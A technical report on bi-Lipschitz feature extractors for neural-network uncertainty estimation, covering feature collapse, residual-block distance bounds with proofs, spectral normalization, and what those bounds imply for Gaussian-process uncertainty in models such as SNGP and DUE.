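# Bi-Lipschitz Feature Extractors: Spectral Normalization, Residual Networks and Gradient Penalties

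## Feature extractors, distances and uncertainty

A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor is a neural network that can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two inputs by more than fixed factors. Machine-learning researchers want such networks mainly for estimating uncertainty. Because these networks roughly preserve distances, the distance between a new input's features and those of the training data can indicate how unreliable the prediction is. Without this property, a network can give an input unlike anything in the training data nearly the same features as a training example, and the model will then make a prediction with unjustified confidence.

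### A classifier in two parts

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a probability for each class. A long stack of layers, the feature extractor, turns the input into a vector of numbers called features. A short output layer then turns the features into predictions. In most classifiers, the output layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

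People usually read the largest softmax probability as the network's confidence. It depends on the gaps between the scores, which can grow without limit. Take two classes and a single feature z, with scores z and −z. At z = 0 each class gets probability 0.5. At z = 2 the first class gets 0.98, and at z = 5 it gets 0.99995. If all the training data had z between −2 and 2, an input at z = 5 would be unlike any training example but would get a higher confidence than all of them. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, attribute the problem to the form of the output layer, whose scores depend on the features' distance from the boundaries between classes, not their distance from the training data.

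Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the effect extends beyond toy examples to networks built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region the class scores are linear functions of the input (plus a constant). As an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it moves outward along a ray and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between scores grow linearly with the multiplier, and the softmax confidence tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input and requires only the very weak condition that no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

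### Uncertainty from lack of data

The softmax output does not reliably express epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a working definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that is high for a previously unseen input and falls once that input is added to the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. A handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 stays ambiguous however many digits the network trains on, and a softmax layer can express that ambiguity by splitting the probability between the two classes.

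An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a house number shown to a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) explain in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, that epistemic uncertainty should be highest on such inputs, so OOD detection has become the usual proxy for its quality. The tester mixes familiar and OOD inputs, computes an uncertainty score for each, and checks whether the OOD inputs score higher. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, as the baseline for later methods.

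The standard summary of such a test is the AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.9, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC is good evidence that a score detects OOD inputs, but weaker evidence about uncertainty in general. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, point out that success at OOD detection does not show the uncertainty estimate to be correct, and that even a perfect estimate need not detect OOD inputs well.

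Calibration error, by contrast, measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 1,000 images and 800 of the answers are right, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points. Low calibration error is desirable but easy to read too much into. Liu and colleagues note that a predictor that ignores its input and guesses according to how common each label is can achieve perfect calibration. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a network calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong when the inputs change.

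These scores matter in practice because they can help decide when a person should take over. *CURA* (2026), a study of language models that predict clinical risk, sorts patients by uncertainty, lets the model handle the least uncertain fraction and leaves the others to clinicians. It measures safety by the expected number of positive cases missed per 1,000 patients in the automated group. However, handing a case over does not guarantee a better outcome. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI models, cites a finding by Jabbour and colleagues that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

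Plain softmax confidence detects OOD inputs better than the theorem of Hein and colleagues might suggest. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely as the theorem requires, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 for softmax scores across common datasets and architectures, with purpose-built methods typically adding only 0.01 to 0.05. They also distrust two-dimensional illustrations, because in two dimensions the most obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training example, and the network has few features to extract. Their caution applies to several illustrations in this literature, including the one below.

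### Reading uncertainty off distances

A Gaussian process is an output layer whose predictions depend directly on distance. It starts from a default prediction with a default level of uncertainty, and each training example reduces the uncertainty nearby. How far this effect extends depends on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two feature vectors. The usual choice is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the vectors. The similarity is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

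With a single noise-free training example and a default variance of 1, the remaining variance at distance d is 1 minus the square of the similarity, which is about 0.01 at distance 0.1, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. With many training examples, the formula needs a matrix to account for their overlap, but the variance still rises towards 1 as a point moves away from all the data. An output layer with this property is called distance-aware.

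Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change thousands of values without changing the content. So although a Gaussian process can in principle use raw pixels, it is instead placed on top of a feature extractor and uses distances between features. Its uncertainty estimates are therefore reliable only if those distances are meaningful.

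### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a two-dimensional problem in which each of the two classes is a round blob of points. They place a grid of unrelated points around the blobs and mark one grid point, far from both classes, with a star. They then train two networks to separate the blobs, and plot where each network maps all the points in feature space.

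The unconstrained network maps the plane onto a single line. This doesn't hurt classification, since one coordinate is enough to tell the two blobs apart. But the star now lies on top of class data, so a Gaussian process that receives these features can't distinguish the star from a training example and will assign the star high confidence. The second network, which has the constraints examined in the rest of this report, roughly preserves the original arrangement of the points and keeps the star well away from both classes.

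Ordinary training does little to prevent collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, consider inputs with two coordinates, both usually within a few units of zero, and a label that depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second coordinate, so it treats (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0), although the training data contain nothing like (1, 1000). This is a mistake if the second coordinate is a blood measurement that a doctor would want to know about, but not if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. Forcing a network to respond to every change in its input can therefore make classification harder.

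Training the extractor jointly with a Gaussian process can make this problem worse. The 2021 paper shows that the usual training objective contains a term that shrinks as the training features line up, so minimising the objective directly pushes them together.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much the softmax layer and overlap in feature space each harm OOD detection on real images. They trained an 18-layer network on each of five image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. On average, they attributed 4.2 percentage points of lost AUROC to the softmax layer (its confident extrapolation and its failure to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones) and 7.4 points to overlap between the features of familiar and OOD inputs. The exact figures are uncertain because the split assumes that their density estimate for the features was accurate. In the same experiment, the overlap almost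 disappeared in networks that were pre-trained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned, which suggests that pre-training could be an alternative to distance constraints.

### Lipschitz constants

Ruling out collapse requires a precise statement of what the feature extractor may do to distances. Write f for the extractor and |x − y| for the distance between inputs x and y. The map f is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants L1 and L2, with 0 < L1 ≤ L2, such that for all pairs of inputs

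L1·|x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L2·|x − y|.

L2 is the upper Lipschitz constant. If L2 = 3, two inputs 2 units apart have features at most 6 units apart. L1 is the lower Lipschitz constant. If L1 = 0.5, the same inputs have features at least 1 unit apart. The map that sends (a, b) to (2a, 0.5b) is bi-Lipschitz with L1 = 0.5 and L2 = 2. The ratio L2/L1 is the distortion, which is 4 for this map and 1 for a map that scales all distances equally.

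The literature calls the upper constant's guarantee smoothness and the lower constant's guarantee sensitivity. Smoothness means that small input changes cannot cause large feature changes. With L2 = 2, a change of 0.01 in the input moves the features by at most 0.02. Sensitivity means that the features must change when the input does. With L1 = 0.5, a change of 10 in the input moves the features by at least 5. Smoothness alone does not prevent collapse, since a function that returns 7 for every input is perfectly smooth but makes all inputs indistinguishable.

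The inequality does not specify what |x − y| should measure. Liu and colleagues state it for a distance that reflects meaningful differences, such as the difference in meaning between two sentences. The constraints used in practice apply to distances between the raw numbers, and the two kinds of distance can be very different.

### Singular values and residual blocks

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix that sends (a, b) to (3a, 0.5b) has singular values 3 and 0.5. The largest singular value, here 3, is called the spectral norm. It is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, so it is also the upper Lipschitz constant of the multiplication.

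Upper Lipschitz constants multiply across successive layers, so two layers with spectral norms 2 and 3 stretch distances by a factor of at most 6. ReLU does not raise this bound because its Lipschitz constant is 1, as *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) notes. But ReLU maps both −1 and −5 to 0, so it has no positive lower constant. Limiting every layer's spectral norm therefore ensures smoothness but does not by itself ensure sensitivity.

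Residual blocks, a standard component of modern networks, can provide the missing lower constant. A residual block computes x + g(x), where the branch g consists of a few layers whose output is added to the unchanged input x. If the branch is contractive, meaning that its upper Lipschitz constant α is below 1, the block has a positive lower constant, as the next section proves.

### Three routes and four models

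Van Amersfoort and colleagues list three ways to obtain a bi-Lipschitz extractor in their 2021 paper:

- **Spectral normalization with residual blocks** rescales each layer's weights during training so that their estimated spectral norm stays at or below a chosen bound.
- **A two-sided gradient penalty** adds a term to the training loss that pushes the size of an input gradient towards a fixed value, from above and from below.
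- **Networks that satisfy the constraint by construction**, such as reversible networks, use only layers that cannot collapse distances, at the price of more memory and harder training.

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) gives a similar list and rates spectral normalization as the best compromise between stability and computing cost.

The four models that recur in the evidence all estimate uncertainty from one pass through one network. A deep ensemble, the usual baseline, averages the predictions of several separately trained networks (commonly five), so it takes several times as much compute.

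- **DUQ** (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, 2020) measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centroid, and trains with a two-sided gradient penalty.
- **SNGP** (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), the model of Liu and colleagues, combines spectral normalization in a residual network with an approximate Gaussian process built from random features.
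- **DUE** (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation, 2021) uses the same kind of extractor with a different approximation, in which a small set of learned points stands in for the full training set.
- **DDU** (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features and treats low density as high uncertainty.

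## The proof that a residual network keeps distances within bounds

If the branch g of a residual block f(x) = x + g(x) changes slowly enough, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, so the block keeps them apart. The proof uses little more than the triangle inequality and gives explicit lower and upper constants.

### One block

Suppose the branch g has an upper Lipschitz constant α below 1, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ α·|x − y| for all inputs x and y. The block's input and output must have the same number of coordinates because the block adds x to g(x).

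The upper bound comes first. The difference between the two outputs is

f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

By the triangle inequality, the length of the sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Here the first vector has length |x − y| and the second has length at most α·|x − y|, so the outputs are at most (1 + α)·|x − y| apart.

For the lower bound, move the branch terms to the other side:

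x − y = (f(x) − f(y)) − (g(x) − g(y)).

The triangle inequality now gives |x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + α·|x − y|. Subtracting α·|x − y| from both sides leaves (1 − α)·|x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)|. This step is known as the reverse triangle inequality: adding one vector to another can shorten it by at most the length of the added vector. Together the two bounds are

(1 − α)·|x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (1 + α)·|x − y|.

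With α = 0.5 and two inputs 10 units apart, the branch outputs differ by at most 5, so the block outputs are between 5 and 15 units apart.

*Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (Bartlett, Evans and Long, 2018) proved these bounds in a study of why deep residual networks are trainable. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, applied them to uncertainty estimation.

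The argument works for any norm (any consistent way of measuring the length of a vector), as long as x − y and g(x) − g(y) are measured with the same norm. Liu and colleagues (2022) state the theorem for a general distance between inputs, which is too broad because a distance based on meaning need not be the length of a vector. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for Euclidean distance, which is the distance that spectral norms control.

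In practice, α comes from the layers inside the branch. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2019) uses branches with three convolutional layers separated by functions such as ReLU, so the product of the three spectral norms is an upper Lipschitz constant for the branch. If each norm is 0.9, α is at most 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Multiplying the branch output by a small factor ρ, as in *Quantum Orthogonal Separable Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), also reduces α, which is then |ρ| times the spectral norm of the weights times the Lipschitz constant of the activation function.

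### No better constants follow from α alone

The branch g(x) = −αx has upper Lipschitz constant α, and its block computes f(x) = (1 − α)x, which multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − α, the lower bound. With g(x) = αx, the block multiplies every distance by exactly 1 + α, the upper bound. Improving either bound therefore requires knowing more about the branch than α.

These blocks do little harm, because each scales all distances equally and a later layer could undo the scaling. A block does more harm when its branch lengthens distances in one direction and shortens them in another. With g(a, b) = (αa, −αb), the block sends (a, b) to ((1 + α)a, (1 − α)b). It attains both bounds at once, and its distortion is (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 3 for α = 0.5.

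The shrinking example refutes a published formula. An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the lower constant of a residual block as 1/(1 + α) and credits it to Behrmann and colleagues. For α = 0.5 this would be about 0.67, but the block f(x) = 0.5x halves every distance. The formula is too large for every α between 0 and 1, because the true constant is 1 − α and (1 − α)(1 + α) = 1 − α², which is less than 1. The gap widens as α grows, and as α approaches 1, the printed constant approaches 0.5 while the true one approaches 0.

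Behrmann and colleagues prove that the inverse of the block has an upper constant of at most 1/(1 − α), which is equivalent to a lower constant of 1 − α for the block. The value 1/(1 + α) is a correct lower constant for the inverse, so the mistake may come from confusing the two maps. The theorems in the main text of Smith and colleagues still hold, since they need only some positive constant, but anyone who uses the mistaken formula to calculate a guarantee will get a wrong answer.

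When α = 1, the lower constant is zero, and a block with the branch g(x) = −x sends every input to 0. The theorem in the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues nevertheless allows α = 1 and concludes that the network preserves distances. Their proof assumes that α is strictly below 1, which the theorem should also require. The 2022 version still allows α = 1, and Jiang and colleagues correct this.

### Twelve blocks

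A residual network feeds the output of each block into the next. The first block leaves two inputs at least (1 − α) times as far apart as they were, the second leaves at least (1 − α) times that distance, and so on. After L blocks with the same α, the bounds are

(1 − α)^L·|x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (1 + α)^L·|x − y|,

where f now stands for the whole stack. If the blocks have different constants, the lower bound is the product of their separate factors 1 − α, and likewise for the upper bound. (Liu and colleagues write the exponent as L − 1 because they count the output layer as layer L.)

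Powers change quickly, as the figures for a network of twelve blocks show:

| Branch constant α | Lower constant (1 − α)^12 | Upper constant (1 + α)^12 | Largest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 10^−12 | about 2,200 | 2 × 10^15 |

If two inputs are 10 units apart, α = 0.1 guarantees that their features are between 2.8 and 31 units apart, which is useful. With α = 0.5, the features could be as little as 0.0024 units apart. With α = 0.9, the guaranteed separation is 10^−11 units, which is too small to distinguish two features of ordinary size at the usual precision of seven significant digits. The network still meets the definition of bi-Lipschitz, but the bounds are too loose to exclude any behavior a user would want to exclude.

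The table describes the worst case. The network reaches the lower constant only if all twelve branches shrink the difference between the same two inputs as much as their Lipschitz bounds allow. A trained network may be nowhere near this case, but how far away it is has to be measured on the network itself, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

The bounds remain useful in deep networks if α is inversely proportional to the number of blocks, L. With α = 1/L, the constants are 0.35 and 2.6 for twelve blocks and 0.37 and 2.7 for a hundred, and they approach 1/e and e as L grows. However, each block can do less, because a block with a very small α is close to the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Liu and colleagues make this point in their 2022 paper. They call strict preservation of distances impossible in practice (mainly because real networks reduce the number of dimensions,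 which a later section covers) and probably undesirable. They recommend tuning the constraint to balance distance preservation against what the network can learn.

### Running a block backwards

A contractive branch also makes the block invertible, meaning that each point in the output space comes from exactly one input. The lower bound implies that it comes from at most one. If two different inputs x and y had the same output, |f(x) − f(y)| would be zero while (1 − α)·|x − y| was positive, which would violate the bound.

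The other half is that every possible output y has some input x that produces it. Such an x must satisfy x + g(x) = y, or equivalently x = y − g(x). Behrmann and colleagues solve this equation by repeated substitution. Start with the guess x₀ = y, and compute

x₁ = y − g(x₀), x₂ = y − g(x₁), x₃ = y − g(x₂),

and so on. Because g is contractive, each change in the guess is at most α times the previous one. The changes therefore die out, and the guesses settle on a value that satisfies the equation. This is an instance of Banach's fixed-point theorem.

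For a one-dimensional example, let g(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x), so that α = 0.5, and suppose the block's output is 3. The input must be 2, since 2 + g(2) = 2 + 1 = 3. If the first guess is 3, the next four are 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625. The error starts at 1 and halves at every step.

The error after n steps is at most α^n/(1 − α) times the size of the first change. Reducing this bound a thousandfold takes 10 steps when α = 0.5 and 66 steps when α = 0.9. To invert a whole network, one inverts the last block first and works backwards. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Behrmann and colleagues found that reconstruction errors became imperceptible after 5 to 20 steps per block. Reconstructing 100 images took 0.15 to 0.75 seconds. Their networks could be inverted partly because Behrmann and colleagues had replaced the usual components for shrinking an image, which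 discard information.

Since a block can shrink distances by a factor of 1 − α, its inverse can stretch them by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α). Bartlett and colleagues add that the inverse is also a residual block, whose branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most α/(1 − α). That branch is guaranteed to be contractive only if α is below 0.5.

Invertibility is a weaker property than a useful lower constant. The function f(x) = x³ is invertible because every number has exactly one cube root. But it sends 0.01 and −0.01, which are 0.02 apart, to two numbers only 0.000002 apart, and the shrinkage gets worse without limit closer to zero, so the function has no positive lower constant. If an output layer computes uncertainty from distances, giving an unfamiliar input unique features does not help much when those features are a millionth of a unit from those of the training data.

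### Why the skip connection is necessary

The skip connection carries x around the branch to the final sum. Without it, limiting the spectral norms gives no lower bound on the distance between outputs. The limit applies only to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, so the smallest can still be zero. For example, the matrix that sends (a, b) to (0.9a, 0) has a spectral norm of 0.9, but it gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in b.

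Spectral normalization can weaken the lower bound on distances in a plain network. It divides the whole matrix by one number, so it shrinks the small singular values along with the large ones. For example, scaling a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5 down to a spectral norm of 0.9 changes them to 0.9 and 0.15. The distortion is still 6, but the lower constant has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15.

With a skip connection, the same scaling has the opposite effect on the guarantee. If the branch multiplies its input by a matrix A, the block multiplies it by I + A, where I is the identity matrix. The singular values of I are all 1, and adding A changes each of them by at most the spectral norm of A. If A has singular values 0.9 and 0.15, the singular values of I + A are therefore at least 0.1. If A is zero, the block returns its input unchanged, whereas a plain layer with zero weights would map every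 input to the same output.

The upper bound holds whether or not the branch is contractive. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives any residual block an upper Lipschitz constant of 1 plus the branch's own, and Jiang and colleagues note that the bound holds for norm bounds of 1 and above. A residual network with a loose norm bound is therefore still smooth and loses only the guarantee against collapse.

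### Branch constants above 1

This loss matters because most models that use the theorem do not satisfy its condition. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work on distance-aware networks typically set the norm bound between 3 and 6. Once α exceeds 1, the lower constant 1 − α is negative, and the lower bound holds trivially because distances are never negative.

Losing the guarantee is not the same as collapsing. Compare three branches in one dimension:

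- g(x) = −x has a constant of 1, and the block sends everything to 0.
- g(x) = 2x has a constant of 2, and the block triples every distance.
- g(x) = −2x also has a constant of 2, and the block computes −x, which preserves every distance exactly.

A residual block collapses two inputs when its branch g cancels the difference between them, and the branch's Lipschitz constant is only an indirect guide to whether this happens. A more direct condition limits the component of g(x) − g(y) that points opposite to x − y. If that component is never longer than β·|x − y|, for some β below 1, the block has a lower constant of at least 1 − β, no matter how large the rest of g(x) − g(y) is. But β is much harder to control during training than a spectral norm.

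*LiD-GLM* (2026) proves that any stack of contractive residual blocks equals a single block x + ν(x), where ν has a finite Lipschitz constant. The proof adds one block at a time. If the stack so far is x + ν(x) and the next branch is g, the new combined branch is ν(x) + g(x + ν(x)). If each branch has a Lipschitz constant of α = 0.5, the combined branch has a constant of at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 after two blocks, and at most (1.5)^12 − 1, or about 129, after twelve. Two blocks that each compute 1.5x reach the bound of 1.25 exactly, since together they compute 2.25x = x + 1.25x.

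So the same function can fail the test when we treat it as one block and pass when we treat it as two. Any two blocks with α = 0.5 have a lower constant of at least 0.25, whatever the constant of their combined branch. A network can therefore have a branch constant above 1 and still have a proven lower bound, but we can't distinguish it from a network that collapses if we know only that constant.

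Behrmann and colleagues trained residual networks without any constraint and tried to reconstruct the inputs by fixed-point iteration. They succeeded for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but failed for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. A failed reconstruction is not conclusive, because the iteration can diverge even when an inverse exists. For example, with the branch g(x) = 2x, the layer computes 3x, which is invertible, but each step of the iteration doubles the error. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is stronger, because Behrmann and colleagues also examined the networks' singular values and reached the same conclusion. They conclude that invertibility without a constraint is possible but unlikely, and hard to predict.

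Smith and colleagues found more encouraging results for a weaker version of the contraction condition that ignores fine detail. They checked whether each branch shrank the coarse, low-frequency part of the difference between pairs of images. Networks with norm bounds above 1 violated this condition fairly rarely. The result covers only the images they tested, so it cannot replace the theorem, which holds for all inputs. It does suggest that training often produces a network that stretches differences less than its norm bound allows.

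### Can near-identity blocks represent every useful map?

The constraint would be a poor bargain if contractive branches could represent only a narrow class of maps. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is a converse to the composition bound, and it shows that with enough blocks the class is wide. Let h be a differentiable, invertible map from d-dimensional space to itself that meets three conditions:

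- **Smoothness.** On a ball of some radius R, the derivative of h changes at a limited rate.
- **A Lipschitz inverse.** The inverse of h has some finite upper constant M, so h has a lower constant of at least 1/M.
- **Positive orientation.** The determinant of the derivative is positive at some point of the ball, which means that h does not turn space into its mirror image.

Then for any number m, there are m functions whose composition equals h exactly on the ball, each the identity plus a branch whose Lipschitz constant is at most of order (log m)/m. With enough functions, every branch is contractive, with a constant as small as one likes.

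Suppose for simplicity that h sends 0 to 0 and that its derivative there is the identity. For a number a between 0 and 1, the map h(ax)/a shrinks the input, applies h and magnifies the result. When a is tiny, this map is almost the identity, because it depends only on how h behaves near 0. When a = 1, the map is h itself. Raising a in m small steps gradually turns the identity into h, and each function in the composition undoes one stage and applies the next. For a general h, the proof first separates out the derivative at one point, which is a matrix, and splits it into near-identity factors using an earlier result by Hardt and Ma.

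The orientation condition is necessary because every contractive block preserves orientation, and so does any composition of them. For example, no stack of such blocks can compute the reflection that sends (a, b) to (a, −b). This is a minor restriction for a feature extractor, since changing the sign of one feature fixes the orientation and loses no information.

The theorem is about what such networks can represent. The number of blocks may have to be very large, and each near-identity function may need a wide branch to approximate it. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the right blocks. The same paper shows that a network with a fixed number of parameters per block can get stuck at a poor solution, even when a perfect one exists and all its blocks are close to the identity.

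The converse also shows how pessimistic the composition bound can be. If a map of the simple kind above has an inverse with an upper constant of 1.2, the map's own lower constant is at least 0.83. The theorem limits the branch constants to B·ln(2m)/(m − 1), where B depends on R, M and the smoothness of h. If B = 3, splitting the map into m = 1,000 functions gives branch constants of at most 0.023. From these constants alone, the composition bound gives a lower bound of (1 − 0.023)^1000, or about 10^−10, even though the map never shrinks a distance by more than 17%.

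## What the bounds imply for an uncertainty estimate

The lower-bound constant L1 helps only if it keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs far from those of the training data on the scale that the output layer uses. In a Gaussian process the kernel sets that scale, so we can calculate how large L1 has to be.

### From distance to similarity

Take the kernel exp(−|h − h′|²/2), where h and h′ are the features of two inputs a distance d apart. The lower bound |h − h′| ≥ L1·d limits their similarity to at most

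exp(−L1²·d²/2).

This limit is below 0.01 only if L1·d is above √(2 ln 100), which is about 3.03.

A 32 × 32 colour image, the format of CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 numbers. If they all lie between 0 and 1, two images are at most √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart, a distance reached only by extreme pairs such as an all-black and an all-white image. For the theorem to guarantee a similarity below 0.01 even for this pair, L1 must be above 3.03/55.4 ≈ 0.055. A network of twelve blocks has L1 = (1 − α)^12, so α must be below about 0.21. Two images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 17 apart, and for them α must be below 0.13. At α = 0.5, the theorem allows the black and white images to have a similarity of 0.9999.

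These limits depend on the units. Liu and colleagues recommend a length-scale of 2 for the kernel, which divides feature distances by 2 before the similarity is computed. This lowers the limit on α for the two squares to 0.17. They also standardise the pixels. Dividing by 0.25, roughly the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixel values, quadruples every distance, and with both changes the limit is about 0.26. Their own CIFAR-10 networks used a norm bound of 6, which is far above this limit and for which the theorem gives no positive L1.

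Low similarity to each training example does not ensure high variance either, because many weak similarities add up. Suppose that 3,000 training examples each have a similarity of 0.01 to a new input and lie in perpendicular directions from it, which is possible in 3,072 dimensions. Together they reduce the variance to 0.77, although any one of them alone would leave it at 0.9999. A guarantee about the variance therefore has to account for the number and arrangement of the training examples, and the bi-Lipschitz inequality only bounds distances between pairs of inputs.

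To make a classifier's probabilities reflect the variance v, SNGP divides each class score by √(1 + πv/8) before applying the softmax. With two classes and a gap of 3 between their scores, the confidence is 95% at v = 0 and 79% at v = 10. Far from the data, the gap also shrinks towards 0, which lowers the confidence towards 50%.

### What the bounds leave undecided

The upper constant guarantees that inputs very close to a training example stay familiar. For twelve blocks with α = 0.1, L1 is 0.28 and L2 is 3.1. The similarity must then exceed 0.9 within a distance of 0.15 and be below 0.01 beyond a distance of 10.7. For images with 256 brightness levels, the first distance corresponds to a typical change of less than one level per pixel value, and the second to about 50 levels. Between the two distances, the theorem allows the network to treat an input as either familiar or unfamiliar.

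The bounds also allow the order of distances to change. In the same network, an input 2 units from a training example may have features 6.2 units away, while an input 20 units from it has features only 5.7 units away. This is a problem for the theory because Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with distance from the training data. A network with a distortion of 11 can fail to meet that definition even with an exact Gaussian process on top.

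The definition itself has a problem because it uses the average distance to the training data. If half the training inputs are at −10 on a line and half are at 10, every point from −10 to 10, including the training inputs, has an average distance of exactly 10. A score that depends only on this average is therefore the same in the empty middle as at the data. A Gaussian process gives the two different uncertainties, so it violates the definition it is meant to illustrate. Later papers avoid this problem by using the distance to the nearest training example.

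Liu and colleagues prove that if SNGP's extractor preserves distances, the predicted probabilities approach equal or very nearly equal values, depending on how one computes them, as the distance from the training data goes to infinity. Every image is a finite distance from the training data, so none reaches this limit.

The proof also assumes the exact kernel, which SNGP approximates with about a thousand random features. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2025) repeats an objection from the DUE paper that, with unlimited training data, SNGP's uncertainty tends to zero everywhere, even far from the data. This happens because the approximation has a fixed number of weights, and every training example helps to determine them. Once all the weights are determined, no uncertainty remains for any input.

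*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* measures distance awareness directly. It samples test points and counts how often the uncertainty rises in the direction away from the nearest training example, where guessing would give about 50%. The task was to locate faces in photographs summarised by 2 to 200 numbers. DUE scored 68% with two numbers and at least 99% with ten or more, but SNGP varied between 55% and 90%. Both models had spectrally normalized extractors, so the output layer may matter as much as the bounds. However, SNGP also located faces much less accurately when it had 100 or more numbers, and poor training may explain some of its low scores.

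### Pixel distance and differences in meaning

The calculations so far use pixel distance. Liu and colleagues argue that preserving it also gives some protection to "semantic" distance, which reflects differences in meaning. For a given pair of inputs, let ρ be the semantic distance divided by the pixel distance. Substituting this into the bi-Lipschitz inequality gives

(L1/ρ)·(semantic distance) ≤ |h − h′| ≤ (L2/ρ)·(semantic distance).

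(Their definition prints ρ and 1/ρ the wrong way round, but the argument works once this is corrected.)

The ratio ρ is small for a photograph and a slightly shifted copy, and large for two sentences that differ only by the word "not", which changes little text but reverses the meaning. To get constants that hold for all pairs, we divide L1 by the largest ρ and L2 by the smallest. This multiplies the distortion by the largest ρ divided by the smallest. If ρ ranges from 0.01 to 1, a distortion of 11 in pixel distance could become 1,100 in semantic distance.

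If L1 is positive, two distinct inputs with different meanings can't have identical features. But the guaranteed separation per unit of meaning is smallest where ρ is large, which is where a slight surface change matters most.

The argument also gives no reason to prefer a trained network to raw pixels. The identity map has L1 = L2 = 1, so its semantic distortion is just the spread of ρ. No other network can get a better guarantee from this argument, yet a feature extractor is meant to improve on pixel distance. Any improvement has to come from what the network learns within the bounds, which the inequality does not describe.

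Measuring ρ would require a formula for semantic distance. Liu and colleagues sketch one that describes each input by a list of attributes, such as the objects in a picture, their colours and the camera angle, each weighted by an expert. Such a list would be very hard to write for real image collections. Liu and colleagues see data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its examples, as a complementary approach. The network learns from these copies which changes should not matter, so its distances correspond better to meaning, but only near the training data.

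### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness by treating prediction as a game against nature. The model assigns a probability to each class, nature picks the label, and the prediction is scored with a penalty such as the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). The training data constrain the labels on familiar inputs, but nature may choose any label on all other inputs. The model's objective is to minimise the worst possible penalty.

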